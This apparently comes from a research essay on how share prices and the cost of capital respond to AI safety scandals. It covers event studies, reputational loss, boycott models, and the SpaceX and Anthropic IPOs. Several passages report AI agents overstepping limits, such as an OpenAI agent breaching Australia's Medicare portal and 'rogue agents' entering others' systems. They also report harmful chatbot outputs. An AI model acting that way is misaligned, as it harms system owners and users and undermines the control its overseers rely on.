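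In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied the same years and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, which was significant well below the 1% level with ordinary standard errors but no longer significant after they corrected the standard errors. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), gives the sample as 119 companies and the window as three days.

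The correction deals with two problems. Share prices often swing more than usual around an event, so calm days beforehand understate the normal variation. Companies that suffer cyberattacks also resemble one another, and their shares tend to move together, so 100 attacks don't provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. If each abnormal return has a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average over n events is

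(σ/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 100, σ = 4% and no correlation, the standard error is 0.4%, so a loss of 0.89% is 2.2 times the standard error and statistically significant. A correlation of just 0.05 raises the standard error to almost 1%, and the same loss is no longer significant. The best estimate of the loss is still 0.89%, but the true loss could easily be zero.

Studies of AI failures need this correction at least as much. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, and the shares of large technology companies often rise and fall together.

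Data theft stood out among cyberattacks, with companies losing an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $1.9bn. Health-sector companies lost 5.2%, or $1.2bn. Maréchal and colleagues found no significant effect for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Ransomware can stop a company from working for days, while data theft mostly harms the people whose data is stolen, many of them customers.

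### Customers, investors and third parties

Research on fraud and fines suggests why it matters whom a failure harms. These studies measure reputational loss, the part of a fall in value that fines, damages and repair costs don't explain. If a company worth $10bn loses 1% of its value when a regulator announces a $10m fine, shareholders lose $100m, of which $90m is reputational loss.

Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, found that damage to reputation accounted for most of what companies lost after accusations of fraud, and court penalties for only a small part. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly later found that companies that broke environmental laws fell in value by about as much as their legal penalties, so they suffered little reputational loss.

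Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured reputational losses at British companies that financial regulators had punished. The regulators published nothing until they imposed a penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine on the same day, and the researchers could subtract the fine from the fall in market value. Reputational losses were almost nine times as large as the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. There was no reputational loss when it had harmed third parties, meaning people who did no business with the company. The sample was only a few dozen cases, but the pattern agrees with the American results on fraud and pollution.

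This is because customers and investors can punish a company by changing how they deal with it. A cheated customer buys less or demands a lower price, and a misled investor wants a higher return. Someone who lives downstream of a polluting factory but doesn't do business with the company can't punish it this way, so their loss affects shareholders only if a court or regulator makes the company pay, or if customers object on their behalf.

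AI scandals can be sorted in the same way:

| Event | People harmed most directly | Likely reputational loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | The people insulted | Small, unless advertisers leave X |
| Grok's sexualised images | The people in the photos | Small, unless advertisers or subscribers object |
| Deaths linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI | Users and their families | Larger, if other users fear the same harm |
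| OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal | A public agency and possibly its patients | Depends on whether businesses fear the same agent |
| OpenAI's much lower revenue figure (not a safety scandal) | Investors | Large |

The last row fits OpenAI's difficulties in autumn 2026, when the investors quoted in the press complained about its finances, not safety. The theory would also help explain why xAI could raise $20bn a few months after Grok's antisemitic posts.

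Character.AI is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies suffer reputational losses when they harm their own customers, because its revenue kept growing after the deaths of its own users. Teenagers who liked the chatbots may not have seen themselves as at risk, and the parents who saw the risk were often not the customers. The lawsuits reportedly scared away investors, but those investors seem to have been worried about legal claims, which are a direct cost and not a reputational loss.

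Harm to third parties can also concern customers. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer system, a business customer can infer that it might misbehave on the customer's own system. Advertisers on X care whether Grok's posts harm third parties because their brands appear next to those posts. In both cases the company could suffer a reputational loss even though it harmed someone it did no business with.

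Harm to third parties can also be ruinous for a company without any reputational loss. The people who lived near the Bhopal plant were not Union Carbide's customers, but the company still lost almost a third of its market value, presumably because investors expected enormous compensation claims. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a disaster with identifiable victims and a court willing to hold the lab responsible.

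Company filings show a similar pattern. Companies must warn shareholders about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their warnings indicate which harms they expect to cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which AI systems failed, made errors or came under attack. For harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power, the figure was 2%. Deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook are an intermediate case. The victims lose money, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Filings omitted the risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud and manipulation.

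These figures are indirect evidence because they measure what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. Companies are also taking more kinds of harm seriously. Before 2024, filings omitted the risk behind 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped social groups, but since then they have omitted it in only 3%. Companies may now expect lawsuits or fines over output like Grok's antisemitic posts, or their lawyers may have started listing every conceivable AI risk after ChatGPT made the subject prominent.

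### How large a loss would have to be

Even a costly scandal might not cause a statistically detectable fall in a newly listed AI lab's share price. If the lab's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 6% a day, a one-day fall has to exceed about 12% (1.96 × 6%) to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For a company worth $1.5tn, roughly Anthropic's value at its IPO, that is a loss of about $180bn.

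The threshold depends on how volatile the shares are and on how many days the researcher includes:

| Daily volatility | One-day threshold | Three-day threshold | One-day threshold for a $1.5tn company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.1% | $44bn |
| 3% | 5.9% | 10.2% | $88bn |
| 6% | 11.8% | 20.4% | $176bn |

The test would detect a true loss exactly at the threshold only half the time, because unrelated news would make the observed fall smaller as often as larger. At 6% volatility, a loss would need to be about 17%, or $250bn, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

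Few of the effects in the research come close to the threshold. The average data breach reduced a company's market value by 1.3%, which would be about $20bn for a $1.5tn company, or a ninth of the threshold. Alphabet's 7.7% fall after the Bard error would be significant if its abnormal returns varied by 2% a day, but not if they varied by 6%. If a lab's shares show no significant fall after a scandal, a researcher can usually conclude only that the scandal did not destroy a very large part of the company's value.

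A shorter window would help when the news arrives at a known time. If volatility is spread evenly over the six and a half hours of a trading day, the threshold for a single hour is about 4.6%, or $69bn. But safety scandals often build up over days. The controversy over Grok's image editor took about two weeks to spread worldwide, and there was no single hour in which the news broke.

Researchers can also average over many scandals, since the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of events. At 6% volatility, an average loss of 1% becomes statistically significant with about 140 independent events. An average loss of 0.1%, typical of the misconduct news that Muktadir-Al-Mukit studied, would require almost 14,000.

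No lab has had that many scandals as a listed company. The first step of an event study needs 120 trading days of prices, which Anthropic, listed since 19 November 2026, won't have until about May 2027. If OpenAI had been listed and equally volatile, the 19 agent incidents it had published by mid-October would have lowered the smallest average loss the test could detect only to 2.7%, or about $34bn per incident at a valuation of $1.25tn.

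## Whether investors demand a higher return for AI risk

An event study can't separate the discount-rate channel from the cash-flow channel, so researchers also compare share returns over the following months and years. If investors require a higher return from companies with risky AI, they will pay less for those shares, which should then earn more on average.

### Why a risk to one company should earn no premium

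Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of 100 companies. Each has a 5% chance a year of a scandal that cuts its value by 20%, and one company's scandal doesn't make another's more likely. A single company's expected loss is 1% a year, with a standard deviation of 4.4%. The portfolio has the same expected loss, but its standard deviation is only 0.44%, because about five companies have a scandal in a typical year.

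The investor will deduct the expected loss from the price of each share, but has little reason to demand extra compensation for uncertainty that has almost disappeared from the portfolio. If one of these shares offered an extra return, other diversified investors would buy it, raising its price until the extra return vanished.

This argument fails if the same risk affects many companies at once. If the 100 scandals could only happen together, the investor would have a 5% chance of losing a fifth of the whole portfolio. Governments could create such a risk by restricting all AI companies after one lab's failure. Economists usually measure a share's exposure to common risk by its beta, the b of an event study. In the standard model, investors require an extra return equal to beta times the market premium, which is the extra return they expect from shares as a whole. With a market premium of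 6%, raising beta by 0.1 adds 0.6 percentage points to the cost of capital.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, found that investing in AI raises a company's beta. They used employees' CVs to measure how quickly American companies added AI staff between 2010 and 2018. For each standard deviation faster that the AI share of its workforce grew, a company's beta rose by 0.05, which would add 0.3 percentage points to its cost of capital. Investment in robotics or other information technology had no such effect.

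But beta rose by 0.08 on the market's better days and by only 0.04 on its worse days, and investors mostly dislike shares that fall with the market. Babina and colleagues think the companies became riskier because AI gave them new opportunities to grow, and the value of those opportunities depends on the economy. An AI company could therefore pay more for capital for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

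The diversification argument also fails if the investors aren't diversified. SoftBank, for example, has so much money in OpenAI that a scandal there would matter to it a lot. Investors might also dislike rare, very large losses more than the standard model assumes. Or some might refuse to own a company at any price, leaving the others to hold more of it.

### A model of careless AI use

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, modelled how a company's carelessness with AI could raise the return that investors require. The chance of a serious failure is

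p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

where z measures how heavily the company uses AI, from 0 to 1, and s measures how well it manages risks such as privacy and product safety, also from 0 to 1. The constant p₀ is the chance of a failure without AI, and η sets how much careless AI use adds. Because of the square, improving a very careless company lowers the risk far more than improving one that is already careful.

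A careless company also loses more when something goes wrong. If L is the expected size of that loss, the company's value is

V = (π − pL) / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly cash flow without a failure, r is the ordinary cost of capital and λ is the extra return for the risk of a large loss. The model makes λ proportional to p × L², so a rare $100m loss raises it more than frequent small losses with the same expected cost.

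The table applies the model to two companies that both use AI as heavily as possible and would earn $100m a year without failures. The numbers are invented, with p₀ at 1% and η and r at 10%.

| | Careful company (s = 0.9) | Careless company (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a failure | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Expected loss from a failure | $60m | $140m |
| Expected cash flow after losses | $99.3m | $87.3m |
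| Required return | 10.04% | 11.78% |
| Value | $989m | $741m |

About half of the difference in value comes from the expected losses, which belong to the cash-flow channel, and the other half comes from the higher required return.

However, the model assumes that investors demand a premium for AI risk but gives no reason why they can't diversify that risk away. Its λ depends only on the company's own failures, which should barely affect a diversified investor. If a share makes up 1% of a portfolio, its independent risk adds only a ten-thousandth of its own variance to the portfolio's variance. A large λ therefore makes sense only if AI failures tend to hit many companies together, or if the shareholders own few other companies.

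### ChatGPT's release as a test

Ceccarelli and Wang tested the model on about 1,800 American companies around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They reasoned that the release alerted investors to the dangers of AI as well as its uses. They used ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, to measure how well companies managed risk. Over two weeks, abnormal returns averaged −2.9% for the 20% of companies with the lowest ratings and about 1.0% for the 20% with the highest.

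The gap narrowed but remained after the researchers accounted for industry, size, debt and other differences. The lowest-rated companies did 2.3 percentage points worse than those in the middle, while differences among better-rated companies were small, which fits the squared term in the model. The penalty was concentrated among the lowest-rated companies with the most AI skills, data and jobs exposed to AI. Privacy and data security mattered most among the parts of the rating that the researchers tested.

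Each additional point on the ratings' 0-to-10 scale was associated with a roughly 1 percentage point lower chance of a cyberattack or data breach in the next two years.

The timing of the price changes is less convincing. In the three days around the release, the relationship between ratings and returns was not statistically significant. It became stronger over two weeks, perhaps because investors took time to understand ChatGPT, but a longer window also includes more unrelated news. Even on the day of the release, the S&P 500 rose by about 3% after the head of the US Federal Reserve signalled smaller increases in interest rates. The result was also not significant with unadjusted ratings from Sustainalytics, one of the other two providers.

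### Lower profits or a higher required return

To find out why the prices fell, Ceccarelli and Wang first checked whether financial analysts had lowered their profit forecasts for badly rated companies. The analysts had not lowered their forecasts for one year, five years or the long term.

Ceccarelli and Wang then looked at put options, which give the owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Some puts pay off only after a very large fall, so they work like insurance against a crash. At low-rated companies, these puts became more expensive relative to other puts after ChatGPT's release. Another measure based on option prices also indicated greater concern about large falls. Ceccarelli and Wang concluded from these results and the unchanged forecasts that investors had raised the return they required.

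The evidence doesn't rule out the cash-flow channel. If investors think a disaster has become more likely, they will pay more for insurance even if they want no extra compensation for uncertainty. Analysts may also forecast the most likely profit and leave out disasters. If a company normally earns $100m and investors discover a 2% chance that it will earn nothing, its expected profit falls to $98m, but its most likely profit, and so the analyst's forecast, is still $100m.

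The option results are also fairly weak. The relationship between the overall rating and the price of crash insurance was significant only at the 10% level and was not clearly stronger at companies more exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang attribute this partly to noisy option data and a smaller sample.

### Two years of returns

If investors required a higher return from careless AI users after the release, those companies' shares should have earned more. Ceccarelli and Wang measured the return from buying the lowest-rated fifth of companies and betting against the highest-rated fifth. Among companies with high AI exposure, this strategy earned about 55% in 2023 and 2024. Among the others, it earned about 16%, nearly all of which standard risk models could explain.

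These returns are too large to be mainly a risk premium. After adjustment for other risks, the strategy earned 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or more than 20% a year. If investors had started to require an extra 20% a year for just two years, the shares would first have had to fall by about 30% relative to the others (1 − 1/1.2²). The gap after ChatGPT's release was only a few percentage points. Most of the later gain must have come from something else, such as good news about the low-rated companies or luck.

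Ceccarelli and Wang are cautious about the size too. The sample had only 211 companies with high AI exposure, and the returns exclude trading costs. They don't claim to have found a new kind of priced risk, and they give more weight to the contrast between the two groups of companies.

### Sam Altman's removal as a second test

Ceccarelli and Wang also tested the idea on OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, because it drew attention to safety without revealing much about what AI could do. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an abnormal return about 0.5 percentage points higher from the day before Altman's dismissal to two trading days after it. The relationship was again stronger at companies with high AI exposure.

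It is unclear whether investors were reacting to safety. They may instead have worried that companies would lose access to OpenAI's products if its staff left. Companies that depended heavily on AI would have had the most to lose, but this worry wouldn't explain why the badly rated ones fell further.

Neither test included AI labs. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology and professional-services companies so that hopes of selling AI wouldn't distort the results. Their sample therefore consists of companies that use AI, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers. A careless lab would have both a high z and a low s in their model, which implies a large penalty. But the model leaves out investors' hopes for enormous growth and what they may learn from a scandal about how capable the lab's AI is.

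### Which AI risks move with returns

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) started from the diversification argument and asked which AI risks are common enough across stocks to earn a premium. She collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Software grouped the articles' words into topics, which Shen matched to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. Four categories had enough matching news for a daily index: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

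Shen then estimated how each share had moved with unexpected changes in each index over the previous three months. Every month she compared the returns of the fifth of shares that had risen most when an index rose unexpectedly with those of the fifth that had risen least. Only the misinformation index produced a consistent difference. The top fifth for that index earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the bottom fifth after adjustment for standard risks, or roughly 6% to 7% a year.

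The "misinformation" index comes from a single topic that is mostly about elections, government policy and AI regulation, so its label is misleading. Its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen therefore treats a rise in the index as good news, because companies then know more about the rules they will face. On this reading, shares with high exposure to the index do badly when policy becomes more uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

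Shen arrived at this interpretation after seeing the result, and it assumes that more misinformation news is good for investors. If the news were bad for them, shares that rose with it would protect them, and they should accept a lower return. The measured exposures were also unstable. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the gap in exposure between the top and bottom groups was only about 5% of its earlier size. Still, the premium also appeared in the period before ChatGPT and in other versions of the statistical test, so the recent surge in AI news can't fully explain it.

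#### What the null results mean

Shen found no reliable premium for privacy, malicious use, or social and environmental harm. A data breach can still lower a company's profits without changing the return that investors require. There may also be no clear premium because investors can diversify the risk, or because the news index measures it badly. The social and environmental category, for example, combines job losses with the electricity use of data centres, which could affect the same share in opposite ways.

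The tests could also miss a premium large enough to greatly reduce a lab's value. In one typical version, the misinformation estimate has a standard error of about 0.26% a month, so only a premium of about 6% a year or more would be statistically significant. If the estimates for the other indexes are equally noisy, the tests could miss a premium of 1% a year. A rise of 1 percentage point in the cost of capital would cut the value of the fast-growing lab in the opening example by a third, from $1,500bn to $1,000bn.

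Three categories went untested because the software matched no news topics to them: discrimination and toxic content (such as Grok's antisemitic posts), harm from people's interaction with AI (such as deaths linked to chatbots), and failures of AI systems (such as OpenAI's rogue agents). Shen's results therefore provide almost no evidence about the scandals that AI labs have had.

### Regulation as a common risk

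Regulation is the most likely way for a scandal at one lab to raise the return investors require across the industry. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) measured how often companies and analysts discussed AI on earnings calls. Among large companies, those that discussed it most had monthly stock returns 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points higher than those that discussed it least, after adjustment for standard risks. Kris Shen attributes the difference to investors demanding compensation for uncertain regulation. When every company counted equally, which gives small ones more weight, the relationship was negative, perhaps because investors accept a lower return for the chance to benefit from AI.

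Past returns can be high because AI companies did better than investors expected, so Kris Shen also estimated expected returns from option prices. Among companies in the S&P 500, the difference was still 0.45% to 0.73% a month, so unexpected good news probably doesn't explain all of it. But a method based on profit forecasts and share prices gave mixed results.

Yanhui Shen treats American executive orders on AI as news that makes policy clearer and helps exposed companies, but Kris Shen found that companies with the most AI discussion lost 1.84% relative to those with the least in the ten trading days after President Biden's order of October 2023. Both could be right if the order made expensive rules more certain. The rules would have lowered expected profits, while the reduced uncertainty would have lowered the return investors required.

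### High returns and hedging

AI-related shares have recently earned far more than any plausible risk premium could explain. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. From January 2024 to April 2026, the shares that moved most closely with growth in AI use earned 0.6% a week (about 31% a year) more than those that moved least with it.

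Investors probably wouldn't demand that much for bearing a risk. Borri and colleagues accept that the spread may instead reflect new beliefs about which companies AI will help or harm. The spread was still 0.34% a week when they excluded weeks when leading labs released models, so it wasn't just a response to new releases. When investors may be changing their beliefs in this way, a high return is poor evidence that they demanded compensation for danger.

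Some dangers could even lower the return that investors require from AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the theory, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but cuts a typical household's consumption by 25%, while the dividends of AI companies more than triple. Because the shares pay most when households most need money, investors accept a lower average return. With a 1% yearly chance of such a leap, AI shares would cost roughly twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

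The possibility of human extinction weakens this effect in the model, because nobody would be left to collect on the insurance. The shares would also be poor insurance if governments taxed away the profits or shut the labs down. But the model shows that investors could believe warnings about powerful AI and still pay more for a lab's shares.

### When some investors refuse to buy

Investors who avoid a company on principle could raise its cost of capital even if other investors ignore the scandal. The longest record of such avoidance comes from alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared them with similar American companies and found that institutions held about 23% of their shares, against 28% for the others. The difference came mainly from investors such as pension funds, universities and insurers, which face more public pressure. Mutual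 funds and independent investment advisers, including hedge funds, did not avoid the shares.

From 1965 to 2006, the sin shares earned 0.26% to 0.29% a month more than similar shares, or 3% to 3.5% a year. Their prices were also 15% to 20% lower relative to measures such as book value, which implies an extra return of about 2% a year. The low prices are some evidence against the objection that the higher returns only reflected tobacco companies' luck in court.

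Hong and Kacperczyk give two explanations. If many investors avoid these companies, the rest have to hold more of each one than they would like, so they demand a higher return. The companies also face more lawsuits. Investors can normally diversify away that risk, but the economist Robert Merton showed that a company's own risks affect its price when only some investors hold its shares. An AI lab facing lawsuits over deaths or sexualised images could be in a similar position.

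But people have disapproved of alcohol and gambling for generations, while a pension fund may forget about an AI scandal within a year. A short boycott would have much less effect on the price, because new buyers would expect the boycotting investors to return. Hong and Kacperczyk also cite a study that found the shareholder boycott of apartheid South Africa had little effect on the valuations of companies doing business there.

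#### How much a boycott raises the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that selling shares on principle hardly affects companies, because other investors will buy them with little inducement. In earlier slides, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) derived an approximate formula for the increase in the cost of capital:

increase ≈ M × d × x/(1 − x) × (1 − ρ²) × k

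Each term affects how hard it is to find other buyers:

- M is the market premium, which reflects how much investors dislike risk.
- d is the shunned companies' share of the whole stock market. A small group of companies is easy for others to absorb.
- x is the share of investors' wealth that refuses to buy. If half refuses, the rest must hold twice as much.
- ρ is the correlation between the shunned shares and the others. If they move almost together, investors will readily swap one for the other.
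- k is the variance of the shunned shares divided by the variance of the market.

Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that if 2% of investors refuse to hold shunned companies, those companies' cost of capital rises by only 0.0044 percentage points. The calculation used a market premium of 6%, shunned companies worth 27% of the market, a correlation of 0.93 and a k of 1. If 33% of investors refuse, the rise is about 0.1 points. They estimate that more than 80% would have to refuse for a significant effect. They also found that companies' share prices rose by an average of 0.24% when they joined an index of socially responsible shares, which was not statistically significant.

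The formula can't explain the 2% a year that Hong and Kacperczyk estimated. In 2001, the managers of around 12% of professionally managed American money avoided some companies on social grounds. Even if they had all avoided the same companies, and those companies had made up 27% of the market, the formula would give only 0.03 percentage points. Lawsuits, luck or a greater reluctance to buy shunned shares would have to account for the rest.

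#### The formula applied to an AI lab

A single AI lab differs from Berk and van Binsbergen's large group of companies. Suppose the lab is worth $1.5tn in a market worth $75tn, so d is 2%. Its shares have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the market and are three times as volatile, which makes k equal to 9. If 10% of investors refuse to buy, the increase is

6% × 0.02 × (0.10/0.90) × (1 − 0.6²) × 9 ≈ 0.08%

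The table shows the effect on the lab's value under two valuation methods, both starting from a 12% cost of capital. The first assumes cash flow that grows by 10% a year forever, and the second assumes a fixed value ten years from now.

| Investors who refuse | Increase in cost of capital | Fall in value, perpetual growth | Fall in value, fixed value in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 points | 0.7% | 0.1% |
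| 10% | 0.08 points | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 33% | 0.34 points | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.69 points | 25.7% | 6.0% |

A refusal by 10% of investors would therefore cost the lab between $10bn and $55bn in value, and a loss at either end of that range would be hard to detect. If the lab's shares were only as volatile as the market, every increase in the table would be a ninth as large.

#### Private labs with few possible backers

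Berk and van Binsbergen assume that anyone who doesn't object can buy the shares. This is roughly true of a listed company, but not of a private lab that depends on a few very large investors. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) quotes them acknowledging that the price falls further when only a small minority is left to hold the shares. These investors end up with concentrated portfolios and want compensation for the extra risk.

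Suppose ten equally wealthy investors can afford a private lab's next round, and it would normally make up 20% of their combined portfolios. If two refuse, the other eight must each hold 25% more. With the same volatility, correlation and attitude to risk as before, the formula gives an increase of 1.7 percentage points:

6% × 0.20 × (0.20/0.80) × (1 − 0.6²) × 9 ≈ 1.7%

That would lower the lab's value by 14% with the ten-year method and by 46% with perpetual growth. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes small changes and a market in which investors can trade freely. But the same refusals that would barely affect a listed lab's value could greatly reduce a private lab's.

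In practice, private labs can limit the damage. A lab can raise money from its suppliers or from new sovereign funds, or it can borrow instead of selling shares, which Hong and Kacperczyk found sin companies did more than others. It could also list on a stock exchange, where far more investors could replace those who refuse to invest.

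## The stock-market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX, which had owned xAI since February 2026, went public that June at a valuation of $1.77tn, and Anthropic followed in November at about $1.5tn. American law requires a company to publish a prospectus before an IPO, describing its business, accounts and main risks. Both companies therefore had to tell investors what could go wrong with their AI shortly before selling them shares.

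Anthropic's share price is a better test than SpaceX's of how investors view an AI lab. Anthropic is the first listed company that does little besides build leading AI models, as Oreskovic (2026) notes in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, while SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. When SpaceX and xAI merged, xAI accounted for $250bn of the combined $1.25tn, or a fifth. If that proportion was the same in June, a scandal that halved xAI's value would have lowered SpaceX's share price by only 10%.

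### Grok in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX named Grok as a risk to its business, warning that some of the chatbot's features, such as the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode, give "less reserved or irreverent outputs", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. SpaceX was also a defendant in "numerous lawsuits" over Grok's image features and promised to defend itself vigorously, according to dev.ua's *SpaceX officially recognizes NSFW features of Grok AI as a risk factor*.

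SpaceX's most serious warning was that regulators' inquiries into sexualised images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Reuters could not tell whether this meant all of SpaceX or only xAI. SpaceX would lose some chatbot users if Indonesia blocked Grok, but the scandal would damage a much bigger business if a government refused to license SpaceX's satellite internet because of Grok.

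Lawyers tend to list remote dangers along with likely ones, so a warning of this kind isn't a forecast. SpaceX had set aside $530m for litigation, which was 0.03% of its IPO valuation. It also kept offering the modes it warned about, so it presumably thought they were worth the risk.

### The letter about "unpriced risks"

In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX published its prospectus, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety groups wrote to prospective investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. WIRED identified the two as Steven Adler, a safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a policy adviser. They had just founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that assesses labs' safety practices. Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also signed the letter.

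Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the leading labs "nearly across the board", so SpaceX might face more regulation and litigation than its rivals. The letter cited Grok's sexualised images, which had led at least 37 attorneys general to demand action, and Grok's earlier unprompted remarks about "white genocide". It also criticised xAI for not publishing a detailed plan to stop people from using its models in cyberattacks. But the letter acknowledged recent improvements, such as an expanded agreement to let the US government test models before release.

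The signatories wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing leading models, since it had just agreed to rent much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted a published plan for safety and governance.

Investors had probably already priced in the incidents themselves. The images had been in the news since January, and any investor who minded could have offered less. The letter is more persuasive about what outsiders couldn't know, such as xAI's plans and the cost of making its work safer. Adler asked how expensive it would be to manage the risks responsibly. Staff alone would cost little compared with SpaceX's value. Replacing xAI's two or three safety workers with 300, at $1m a year each, would cost $300m a year. At a required return of 10%, paying that forever would lower SpaceX's value by $3bn, or 0.2%. Delaying releases or banning a profitable feature could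 cost far more.

Others objected to SpaceX's accounts. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained that SpaceX had left out any consideration of testing xAI's assets for impairment (an unexpected loss of value that a company must report), according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, to delay the IPO because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. The IPO went ahead in June.

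### SpaceX's price and later trading

SpaceX raised $75bn, the most it had hoped for. Its banks then sold extra shares, which brought the total to about $86bn. Banks usually do this only when the shares are trading above the IPO price, a sign of strong demand. Investors paid $135 a share, 28% more than the split-adjusted price implied by the xAI merger four months earlier.

SpaceX thus raised all the money it wanted despite the letter, but worries about Grok could still have lowered the share price slightly. A 1% discount would have cut the company's value by about $18bn, and nobody could have told whether it came from worries about Grok or doubts about rockets.

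The shares then rose about 50% above the IPO price before falling, according to *50% Rise Forces Regret* (Coleman, 2026), which linked the fall to SpaceX's deal with the coding company Cursor and to brokers' rules on early sales. *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) Shares Crater After Options Launch* (Prior, 2026) put the high at roughly $225 and the later low at about $147, a 35% fall within June. Neither article blamed Grok, though both appeared in minor outlets.

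In *SpaceX Drops 4% on Agreement to Testify in New York City*, Moadel (2026) linked a 4% fall in SpaceX's shares on 13 October to the company's agreement to testify in a New York City Council inquiry into AI safety. The link is weak. Intuitive Machines, which builds lunar landers and has no chatbot, fell 6% the same day. The agreement is also very unlikely to have caused so large a loss, since 4% of SpaceX's IPO valuation is about $71bn, more than a quarter of what it paid for the whole of xAI.

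The effect of the lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed over Grok's images on 23 November is hard to isolate because the whole market rose that day. Nvidia's shares rose 31% because Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive, and they lifted the Nasdaq index by more than 6%, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：AI交易强势反弹，纳指涨超2%，Anthropic涨近11%* (2026). With a b of 1.5, SpaceX's expected rise would have been 9% or more, so the result of an event study would depend far more on the estimate of b than on the lawsuits.

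### Anthropic's valuations before the IPO

Anthropic had no public price until November, but it had sold shares privately four times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Sale | Valuation, including new money | Rise since previous sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round | $61.5bn | |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $183bn | 198% |
| February 2026 | Funding round | $380bn | 108% |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $965bn | 154% |
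| November 2026 | IPO | $1.49tn | 54% |

The smallest rise came in the period when Jacob Coxon resigned. Revenue also grew more slowly and AI shares fell in that period, and no company can keep doubling in value every few months.

Investors were already asking what might lower the IPO price before Coxon resigned. Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note published before the filing became public, PitchBook scored Anthropic on several kinds of risk. PitchBook expected investors to demand a risk premium if Anthropic had no credible plan to buy computing from several suppliers after 2029, which is a business concern rather than a safety one.

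PitchBook scored governance separately, at 8.0, and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room for a fall than a rise. The open questions included whether Anthropic's founders would control the votes and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, would keep its powers. An investor could dislike such a trust because it might put safety ahead of profit, the same reason OpenAI's investors disliked its nonprofit board.

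### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and told buyers that it might not always put their interests first. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that buyers should try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

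In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The evaluation group METR had just found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), this finding supported Coxon's concerns. Investors might have welcomed it, since faster development could also mean faster growth.

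On the first day of trading, Amodei said at the Nasdaq that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He compared this to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200.

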